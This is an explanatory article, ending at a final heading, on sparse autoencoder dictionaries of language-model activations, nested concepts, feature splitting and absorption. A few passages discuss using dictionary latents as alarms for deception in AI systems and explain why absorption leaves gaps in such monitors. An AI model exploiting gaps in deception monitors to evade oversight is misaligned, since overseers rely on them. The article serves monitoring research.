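# Nested concepts in sparse dictionaries of model activations, and what they mean for monitoring

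## How a sparse dictionary describes what a model represents

A sparse dictionary is a list of directions learned from a neural network's internal activity. A sum of a few entries can represent any single snapshot of that activity. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept, such as text in Arabic script, a DNA sequence or an apostrophe. They learn these dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activity of a larger one. Since 2023 they have done this for language models ranging from one-layer toy models to GPT-4.

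However, concepts are nested. Every dog is an animal, and lying is one kind of deception. Sparse dictionaries have trouble with nested concepts because of how people train them. This matters most for monitoring, because a monitor usually has to catch a broad concept, such as deception or harmful requests, and not just one of the narrower concepts inside it.

### Concepts as directions

For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a list of numbers at each of its layers, called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector has 512 entries. Most entries track more than one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

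The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A concept as the model represents it is called a feature.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that, so the directions have to overlap. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks but cautioned that it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. Overlap causes interference, which means that a reading along one feature's direction also includes part of any overlapping feature that is present.

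Interference does little harm if features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features stored in a single number, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A positive number means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently, that happens on one input in 10,000, and the readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for only half, however rare the features are. Reading the features by sign requires a nonlinear step, here the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

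### The autoencoder and its loss

The idea of describing data as a sum of a few learned pieces is older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding in 1996 for photographs of natural scenes, and the pieces they obtained looked like short edges. In the autumn of 2023 two groups brought the approach to language models within weeks of each other: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Both used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input:

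```
encoder:  z = σ(Ex + b)
decoder:  x̂ = Dz + c
loss:     ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity cost of z)
```

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ its reconstruction. The autoencoder's units are called latents, and the code z has one number for each. Row i of the matrix E, the bias bᵢ and the nonlinear function σ together determine whether latent i fires and how strongly. Column i of D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and c is a constant offset. The columns of D usually have length one, since otherwise training could reduce the sparsity penalty just by lengthening the columns and shrinking the codes. There are normally many more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors.

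Three ways of enforcing sparsity are common. The L1 version, which both 2023 papers used, takes ReLU for σ and adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the entries of z. The TopK version keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The JumpReLU version sets each latent to zero below its own learned threshold and penalises the number of latents that fire. That number, averaged over inputs, is the L0 of the dictionary, so a lower L0 means a sparser description.

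The choice of version seems to have little effect on whether people can make sense of the latents. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, compares JumpReLU, TopK and a third variant. It finds little discernible difference between them in human ratings or in a test with explanations written by a language model.

### A small example

Take a model whose activation vector has only two numbers, and three features: French text, with direction (1, 0); a mention of a dog, with direction (0.6, 0.8); and program code, with direction (−1, 0). French and code point opposite ways, which works as long as they rarely turn up together. A French sentence about a dog might have the activation vector

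```
x = 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6)
```

Projecting x onto the French direction gives 4.2 instead of 3 because the dog direction overlaps with it. The encoder can correct for this, since its rows need not equal the decoder's columns. In this example, its rows are (1, −0.75) for French, (0, 1.25) for dog and (−1, 0.75) for code, and every bias is zero. Applying them to x gives 3, 2 and −3. ReLU sets the −3 to zero, so the encoder outputs z = (3, 2, 0). The decoder then computes 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6), which is exactly x. Two latents fired, so the L0 on this input is 2.

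With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, the reconstruction error is zero and the penalty is 0.2 × 5, so the loss is 1.0. Lowering the French entry from 3 to 2.9 raises the squared error to 0.01 but reduces the penalty to 0.98, for a total of 0.99. The L1 penalty therefore makes codes systematically too small, which Gao and colleagues give as one reason to prefer TopK.

A fourth latent pointing along x would lower the loss further, to about 0.90, because it could reconstruct x exactly by firing alone with strength 4.49. Few people would call "French text about dogs" a basic concept, but the loss doesn't measure whether a latent represents one.

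For this reason, careful authors distinguish features from latents. A feature is a concept that the model works with, and a latent is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, which may or may not match a feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) makes this distinction. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that activates one latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by filling the space with directions, but it would be useless for understanding anything.

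Real dictionaries also leave out a good deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

### What a label is worth

The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels. To label one, people run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the label is therefore based on a set of examples rather than on the latent's direction itself.

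Because a dictionary can have thousands of latents, a language model usually writes their descriptions. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adopted, the language model describes a latent from sample passages, then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. By this measure, their latents were on average far easier to interpret than single neurons, though the scores could still be modest. The first five latents in one dictionary scored from −0.11 to 0.57, and the one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19.

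How good is a labelled latent as a detector? Two numbers are needed:

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are true cases.
- **Recall** is the share of true cases that get a flag.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages are deceptive, and a latent fires on 60 messages, 57 of them deceptive. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 57%. Someone who reads its top examples will probably see only deceptive messages and label it as a latent for deception. The top examples include only messages on which the latent fired, so the reader won't see the 43 deceptive messages it missed. Reading them therefore checks the latent's precision but not its recall.

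The check on a latent's precision covers only its strongest firings, and precision can be much lower when the latent fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active. Its recall was also incomplete, since in a random sample it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another latent specific to Arabic script fired on exactly those five. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found a latent that fires on only some apostrophes, while other latents cover cases such as "we'll" and "don't".

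These gaps came to light because a simple program can recognise Arabic script or an apostrophe, but no simple program can recognise deception. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a test that needs no such program. They gave a language model passages that activate a latent, had it write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many activated the latent. In a dictionary of about a million latents for the model Gemma 2 2B, they tested 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages did not explain the failures. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for further real examples.

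Of the 1,347 well-labelled latents, 82 (about 6%) failed the test. But the test is lenient because it compares a latent only with its own examples. A latent that reliably covers one kind of deception would score perfectly even if it missed the rest. Tian and colleagues also excluded about four fifths of the latents they sampled because those latents fired too rarely or stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short.

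### Probes and ready-made alarms

The obvious alternative to a sparse dictionary is a linear probe. Researchers label activation vectors by whether the concept is present, then fit a classifier, typically by logistic regression, that flags an input if a weighted sum of the vector's entries exceeds a threshold. The weights define a single direction, much like a latent's, but researchers fit it to the concept they care about and can measure the probe's recall on labelled data held back from training.

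Shi and colleagues note that a probe can pick up a property that the model never uses, and that a poor score does not prove that a feature is absent, since some features in superposition can be read well only by a nonlinear decoder. Still, where the two have been compared, probes have tended to detect known concepts better than dictionary latents do. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a simple task, identifying the first letter of a word, and compared a probe for each of the 26 letters with the best-matching latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. No dictionary matched the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with a high L0.

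Latents could be useful to an overseer because a dictionary is trained without labels and might reveal concepts that nobody had listed, whereas a probe needs labelled examples and finds only what somebody thought to label. Safety was part of the motivation from the start. Cunningham and colleagues open with the worry that AI systems might come to deceive people, and Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature among the uses of a good decomposition. In dictionaries for larger models, researchers have since found latents whose top examples concern lying and deception. It seems that an overseer could use such a latent as a ready-made alarm, raising a flag whenever its activation is above zero.

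That only works if the latent fires on all cases of deception, which its top examples cannot show. Chanin and colleagues warn that latents may be inherently unreliable classifiers because of what they call absorption, where a latent for a broad concept does not fire on some of the narrower cases. They name deceptive behaviour as an example of where this matters.

### A list without order

In every version of the autoencoder described above, the order of the latents doesn't matter. Swapping two rows of E, along with the matching biases and columns of D, changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. It is therefore natural to read the output as a bag of concepts, made up of the latents that fired.

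Bolik and colleagues tested whether adding adjectives to a noun preserves the latents that the noun activates. A yellow shovel is no less a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Wide enough dictionaries worked this way on synthetic data. On real language models, tested with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives before each, some latents that had fired for the bare noun stopped firing, and changes in the set of active latents did not match human judgements of how much the concept had changed.

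Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, object to treating a dictionary's latents as a flat list. A standard dictionary may have separate latents for dogs, corgis and greyhounds, but it doesn't record that corgis and greyhounds are kinds of dog.

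## What it means for one concept to contain another

Containment between concepts can be defined in three ways. The first is about the things the concepts describe, as in "every dog is an animal." The other two are about latents in a dictionary. When researchers call one latent the parent of another, they may mean that the two fire together in a certain pattern, or that their directions have a certain arrangement. On real dictionaries, the three definitions often give conflicting results.

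### Inclusion between sets

On the most familiar definition, a parent contains a child if every instance of the child is also an instance of the parent. Zhang and colleagues build a theory of dictionaries on this idea. They treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. A latent also picks out a set, namely the inputs on which it fires. Asking whether a latent has learned a concept then means asking how well two sets match, and they distinguish three standards:

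- **Detection:** the latent fires on every instance of the concept, and possibly on other inputs too.
- **Separation:** the latent fires on every instance and on nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation:** the region where the latent fires matches the concept across the whole space of activation vectors, including parts where the data has no points, up to a small error.

Detection amounts to perfect recall, and separation adds perfect precision. Detection alone is cheap, since a latent that always fires detects everything.

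Whether latents can separate a concept from everything else depends on where its instances lie. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate a concept exactly when the convex hull of its instances does not overlap or touch the convex hull of everything else. A group of latents, which counts as firing when all its members fire, can separate a concept as long as no other input lies inside the concept's hull or on its edge.

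Suppose an activation vector were a single number, with plants below 1, cats near 2, dogs between 3 and 4, and horses near 6. One latent that fires above 1.5 separates animals from plants. No single latent separates dogs from the rest, because cats are below them and horses are above. Two latents can, if one fires above 2.5, the other fires below 5, and we count only the inputs where both fire. But if wolves were at 3.5, no group of ReLU latents could pick out the dogs and exclude the wolves, because latents that all fire at 3 and at 4 also all fire everywhere in between.

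Nesting causes trouble because a latent that separates a child from its parent has to exclude the rest of the parent, including siblings that are likely to lie close to the child because they share so much with it. A larger dictionary provides more boundaries, but it can't help in the wolf case. These theorems concern only whether suitable latents exist, not whether training would find them. They don't carry over directly to TopK dictionaries, where a latent with a positive score can still be excluded if its score isn't among the k largest.

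Zhang and colleagues also describe how the sets in a trained dictionary fit together. For any set of inputs, one can find all the latents that fire on every one of them, then collect all the inputs on which those latents fire together. This gives the smallest set the dictionary can mark out that contains the original inputs. When ordered by inclusion, these sets form a concept lattice, in which any two sets have a smallest set containing both and a largest set contained in both. Building the lattice requires no human labels, so researchers can compare it with a human hierarchy.

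Zhang and colleagues tested whether latents nest the way their labels do in 36 dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B. They used labels that are nested by definition. For example, every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each label, they took the most selective latent that fires on at least 70% of the label's cases. The child's latent fired on a proper subset of the inputs that activated the parent's latent in only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs. In 39% of pairs, the parent and child shared a latent or had equivalent ones, and in 29%, neither latent's set of inputs contained the other's. One reason is that the latent chosen for a letter tends to respond to that letter anywhere near the start of a word, so the prefix "tw" ended up under "w" instead of "t".

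### Inclusion between firings

The second definition ignores the human labels and looks only at the latents. One latent is the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this activation coverage and write it as a ratio:

```
coverage = (number of inputs on which parent and child both fire)
           / (number of inputs on which the child fires)
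```

A pair qualifies if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. Such measures are convenient because anyone can compute them for every pair of latents in a dictionary. Cao and colleagues argue that high coverage is necessary but far from sufficient for a parent-child relation, and give two cases from dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small.

In one dictionary, a latent was active on 20% of all tokens and had no meaning that Cao and colleagues could identify. Most of the interpretable latents had perfect coverage under it, so it counted as the parent of almost everything. Cao and colleagues attribute this to how often it fires. Frequency alone can't explain it, because a latent that fires on a random 20% of tokens would give a coverage of only about 0.2. The dictionary also allows a child to fire only if its assigned parent has fired, which guarantees perfect coverage for the assigned pairs.

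The other case is harder to dismiss. A "time" latent, which fires mainly on words such as "today" and "morning", had three apparent children. Two covered narrower cases of the same concept, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The "time" latent fired only weakly on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero, so the political latent appeared to be its child. Cao and colleagues found a similar mismatch, at a coverage of 0.98, in a dictionary without assigned parents.

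Their remedy is a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. A true parent should help to rebuild the child's concept and not merely be active at the same time:

```
score = min( d*·d_child , d*·d_parent )
```

Here d_child and d_parent are the two decoder directions, and d* is the direction of the child's concept in the model. All three have length one, so each product measures how closely a latent's direction aligns with the concept. The minimum is high only when both latents align with it. Cao and colleagues estimate d* by training a linear probe to pick out the tokens on which the child latent fires. The "time" latent aligned well with the probes for its two real children and much less well with the probe for the political one.

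The reconstruction condition can't fully replace coverage, as a counterexample from Cao and colleagues shows. One of the real children of the "time" latent fires on "Monday". A latent for numerical prefixes, such as "Mon" and "Poly", aligned with the "Monday" probe slightly better than the "time" latent did, presumably because the tokens look alike. By alignment alone, the numerical-prefix latent would be the better parent. Coverage is meant to rule this out by requiring a parent to be broad enough to include the child's cases.

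Both conditions describe latents, and a latent can be a poor copy of a concept. Zhang and colleagues found latents for weekdays in their Gemma dictionaries, but 60% of the time these were not nested inside the latent for "time", even though weekdays are a matter of time. Coverage can be low because two concepts are unrelated, or because the parent's latent fails to fire in places where the child is present. Finding such gaps requires measuring coverage against labelled cases of the child concept, and not only against other latents.

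### A shared direction plus a refinement

The third definition concerns how the model itself arranges concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive an arrangement from a requirement on what a concept's direction should do. They work at the model's last layer, which has one vector for the text so far and one for each token in the vocabulary. A token is more likely to come next when its vector has a larger inner product with the text's vector.

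They begin from sets: mammal is subordinate to animal because every token for a mammal is a token for an animal. They then require that adding the "animal" vector to the text's vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. Adding a vector v changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

```
v · (g(dog) − g(cat))
```

where g(dog) and g(cat) are the vectors of those tokens. For the odds to stay the same, this has to be zero, so every animal word must have the same product with the animal vector. In an ideal representation, a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. Moving from "some other animal" to "dog" is also a change within the animals, so the animal vector has to be perpendicular to it too. This gives the main result:

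```
child = parent + refinement,   with the refinement perpendicular to the parent
```

For example, let animal be (1, 0, 0), dog (1, 1, 0) and cat (1, 0, 1). Dog minus animal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. Dog and cat have a cosine similarity of 0.5, entirely because they share a parent. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Park and colleagues also show that mutually exclusive siblings must form a simplex (a triangle for three siblings, a tetrahedron for four, and so on) if the model can set their probabilities freely. If three siblings lay on one line, no direction would raise the probability of one without changing the odds between the other two.

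To test this, they took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of kinds, and estimated a vector for each from the token vectors of Gemma 2B. When they estimated the vectors from 70% of a category's words, the other 30% projected onto them about as predicted, while random words projected close to zero. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child's refinement was also close to zero. Adding the direction from plant to animal changed the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. Individual mammal-reptile pairs varied, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

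If models do arrange concepts this way, a single latent can always pick out a child, because each child extends in its own direction. In the example above, a latent that fires when the second coordinate is above 0.5 responds only to dogs. But it is just as easy to build a latent that responds to every animal except dogs. With the encoder row (1, −1, 0) and a bias of −0.5, the score is 0.5 for a cat or an unspecified animal, and −0.5 for a dog or for something at the origin that is not an animal. So this arrangement in the model doesn't guarantee that the dictionary will have a latent for all animals, which also depends on the loss used to train the dictionary.

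### How much the geometry proves

Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so perpendicular vectors are not surprising there. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique posted online, repeated the plots with emotion words and with five categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories also looked perpendicular and formed simplices. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, obtained the same plots from random, untrained token vectors.

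The longer version puts much of the blame on whitening, a step that rescales the space so that token vectors spread equally in all directions. Park and colleagues need this step, and without it the perpendicular pattern disappears. The critique gives an invented example. Take six tokens, a to f, whose vectors whitening has made exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". With vectors of length one and the blegg vector as the average of its members, the blegg vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The product of the blegg vector with the lant's refinement is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as the theory predicts, although the categories mean nothing. (The critique uses the sum of the members where this example uses the average, and with the sum the product is −2. The average matches Park and colleagues' scaling.)

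Park, the first author of the original paper, accepted in a reply that the first version had lacked baselines. The revised version has two. The first replaces the parent with a random category. The cosine is then far from zero, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. The second shuffles the token vectors among the words, which destroys their meaning but keeps the nesting of the word lists. The cosine then stays near zero. This is the blegg effect, and both sides agree that nested lists produce the pattern by themselves. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's list was no longer wholly inside the parent's. The pattern remained for the real vectors but disappeared for the shuffled ones, which had cosines of around −0.2.

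This seems to answer the objection that the pattern is an artefact, at least for the perpendicular refinements. The simplices are weaker evidence, because almost any small set of points in a high-dimensional space forms a simplex.

However, the surviving pattern may simply reflect which words appear together in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, note that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They built artificial word vectors from that curve alone, without a language model, and ran the 70% test on them. Refinements were again nearly perpendicular to parents, and shuffling the parents again broke the pattern. Their theory also predicts that the main directions of variation split the hierarchy from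 coarse to fine, for example plants from animals first, then birds from fish. They found the same order in Gemma 2B.

The geometry reflects how people use words, but it isn't evidence that the model has a special mechanism for "is a kind of". Word co-occurrence can be enough to pass a test for this geometry, so passing doesn't establish that one concept contains another.

### Kinds, parts and companions

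Three relations between concepts are easy to confuse. A dog is a kind of animal. A wheel is part of a car but is not a car, and a text can mention a wheel without involving a car. Thunder usually comes with lightning, but neither is a kind or a part of the other.

Set inclusion distinguishes kinds from parts if it covers all possible inputs and not just a sample. Every dog is an animal, but a text can mention a wheel without mentioning a car. If every text in a finite sample that mentions wheels also mentions cars, a "car" latent could fire wherever a "wheel" latent does. Writing counterexamples and seeing whether the parent's latent still fires would test this. The labels still need care, because "dog" in "toy dog" doesn't refer to an animal, and Park and colleagues assign each token in their word lists to its categories regardless of context.

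Some part-whole relations can be reworded as inclusion. Tokyo is not a kind of Japan, but everything located in Tokyo is located in Japan. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied both part-whole and "is a kind of" relations in the middle layers of four models, including names longer than one token. They fitted a linear map from a child's activation vector to its parent's, used it to find a direction for each parent, and tested these directions on held-out branches of the hierarchy. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method identified the right parent for 70% of places, where the relation is part-whole, and for 75% of organisms and 88% of people, where it is "is a kind of". Each domain had its own subspace, but the arrangement inside the subspaces was similar. These results suggest that a researcher would struggle to tell from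 the geometry alone which relation it encoded.

To test whether the models use these directions, Sakata and colleagues also replaced one parent's direction with another's and checked whether the new parent became the more likely answer. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parent 80% of the time, but swapping them changed the answer only 12% of the time. The method's placements at different levels of a hierarchy were also sometimes inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but then placed them among the fish. Set inclusion can't fail in this way, because any set that contains the cetaceans also contains the dolphins.

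### More than one parent

Many real concepts have several immediate parents, but a tree allows each concept at most one. A phishing email, for example, is a case of both deception and cybercrime, and neither of those contains the other. Inclusion between sets allows several parents, and so does activation coverage.

The geometry also allows a concept to have two parents, since the perpendicular rule applies to one parent and one child at a time. If deception is (1, 0, 0) and cybercrime is (0, 1, 0), phishing could be (1, 1, 1). Subtracting deception leaves (0, 1, 1) and subtracting cybercrime leaves (1, 0, 1), each perpendicular to the parent that was subtracted.

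Some evidence suggests that models represent such overlaps. Bo Xiong's *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes each concept by a set of attribute directions and infers that one concept falls under another from how strongly it projects onto the other's attributes. When compared with WordNet, these inferences had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of up to 77 out of 100. The method can also combine two concepts into a broader one, such as dog and wolf into "predator", which cuts across the usual classification by species.

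Most of the evidence for a tidy hierarchy comes from data in which each concept has a single parent. WordNet is not a tree, but Park and colleagues used only one parent when a category had several, and Nava and Wyart kept the parent that gave the longest path from the root. Sakata and colleagues used datasets in which every entry has one parent. Zhang and colleagues did not impose a tree on their Gemma dictionaries, and found prefixes that lay under both their first and their second letter. They take this as a reason to build dictionaries around lattices or graphs. A dictionary organised as a tree could place phishing under deception or cybercrime, but not both.

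## How dictionary size splits or merges concepts

Researchers choose a dictionary's width, the number of latents it contains, before training. Shi and colleagues note that width is separate from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. Wide and narrow dictionaries both distort nested concepts. A broad latent tends to break into narrower ones in a wide dictionary, while a latent for one concept picks up parts of others in a narrow dictionary.

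### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting after training dictionaries of several widths on the same layer. Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

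Two of the three latents were easy to label, since one responded more to letters and the other to digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which became clear only after someone noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. Together the three covered about the same tokens as the single latent in the smaller dictionary, but none covered base64 as a whole.

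The narrower latents also matched differences in what the model predicts. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, many in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes that set with one latent per cluster. If so, the exact width matters less than it seems to. They also noticed that latents at one width could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so the refinement was more complicated than a tree.

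### Counting the pieces

Chanin and colleagues found a simple split in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with an uppercase "L", so detecting the letter regardless of case requires both.

They measured splitting with a k-sparse probe, which is a linear probe that can use only k latents:

1. Fit a probe for the concept on all the latents, with an L1 penalty on its weights, and keep the k latents with the largest weights.
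2. Train a new probe on those k latents alone and compute its F1 score.
3. Increase k by one. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, count the concept as split.

Chanin and colleagues looked for splits by training probes to identify a token's first letter from k dictionary latents. For "L", F1 jumped when k went from one to two, but for "N" it hardly changed. They counted an increase of more than 0.03 as a split, a threshold they chose after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. They found more splits in dictionaries with a lower L0, meaning fewer latents are active per token.

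The threshold can cause the test to miss small splits. Suppose the main latent has perfect precision and covers 80% of the concept's cases. Its F1 is 2 × 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.89, and adding a latent for the remaining cases raises it by 0.11. If the main latent covers 95%, its F1 is already 0.974, and the rise of 0.026 is below the threshold. A latent with perfect precision could therefore lose almost 6% of a concept's cases to another latent without the test reporting a split.

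### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether a wider dictionary finds new concepts or only divides the old ones more finely. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They use "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features, none of which can be broken down further.

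Stitching adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that was missing and is called novel. If the error rises, the dictionary is now adding the same content twice, and the latent is called a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so latents were classified by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary. For Gemma, the cutoff was 0.4.

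In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel relative to the 768-latent dictionary. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 13% higher.

The other 879 latents mostly represented things already in the smaller dictionary. Swapping them in for their counterparts improved reconstruction and lowered L0 on average. Doubling the width therefore added both new concepts and finer versions of old ones. The smaller dictionary lacked the concepts that the novel latents represent, which is evidence against treating a small dictionary as a summary of a large one.

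### Composition

Some of the reconstruction latents each closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues take this as a sign of composition, where one latent stands for a combination of concepts that can also occur separately, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". Splitting instead divides one concept into narrower kinds, such as uppercase and lowercase "L".

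Three colours and three shapes can be combined in nine ways. A red triangle activates two latents in a dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, but only one in a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination. The L1 penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, just as it favoured a single latent for French text about dogs. But that dictionary has no latent for "red", so anyone looking for red things has to know about all three red combinations. Phishing, which has two parents, could similarly end up with its own latent.

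Leask and colleagues tested how far latents break down into parts by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby included parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

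This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries are not basic units, but it doesn't show that the parts they decompose into are basic. The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it is itself a sparse autoencoder whose width the researchers had to choose. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods do not identify canonical units, and advise trying several widths and using the one that suits the task.

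### Does splitting ever stop?

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that every optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must meet, ignoring the limits of any particular encoder. One condition is that no latent may fire only when another fires. A latent for labradors and a latent for dogs would violate this, because the labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does. Dorrell proves that such a pair can't be optimal unless the two directions are identical. Replacing the dog latent with one latent for each breed removes the problem, because the breeds are mutually exclusive.

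On this account, the loss would cause splitting even if the model had a good direction for "dog". Consistent with this, Dorrell found no strict parent-child pairs among 3,700 frequently active latents (about 14 million pairs) in a dictionary for GPT-2 small, on text like the training text. Such pairs did appear on other text. For example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was.

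Representing a data point with one latent adds less to the loss than combining two with different directions, so with unlimited width, splitting can continue until every point has its own latent. Points that lie on the same ray can share a latent, and when Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four fired. Activation vectors from a language model are unlikely to lie on so few rays. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that even when the data form a plain circle, dictionaries can slightly reduce their loss by covering it with more latents that each fire less often; the extra latents do not represent new concepts.

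A strong enough sparsity penalty can stop the feature count from growing with the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. Its experiment used a small network trained on three artificial tasks, so the number of meaningful features had a known limit. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With 0.01 it kept growing, and with 10 the features disappeared. This agrees with Dorrell's theory, in which an extra latent lowers the loss only if the reconstruction of some data point is off by more than λ. It is harder to reconcile with the Gemma Scope result, where sparser dictionaries had more splits, but that result counts the pieces of a single known concept rather than all the features in a dictionary.

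*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) provides more evidence that splitting comes from the method. It compares transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, with a method that decomposes a model's weights. When the transcoders' width increased from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion, and a further check indicated that this growth came from splitting rather than new concepts. The weight-based method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components however many were available. That count alone doesn't prove that the components are the right ones, but it shows that a decomposition of a language model need not keep splitting as its capacity grows.

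### Harm, or a choice of grain

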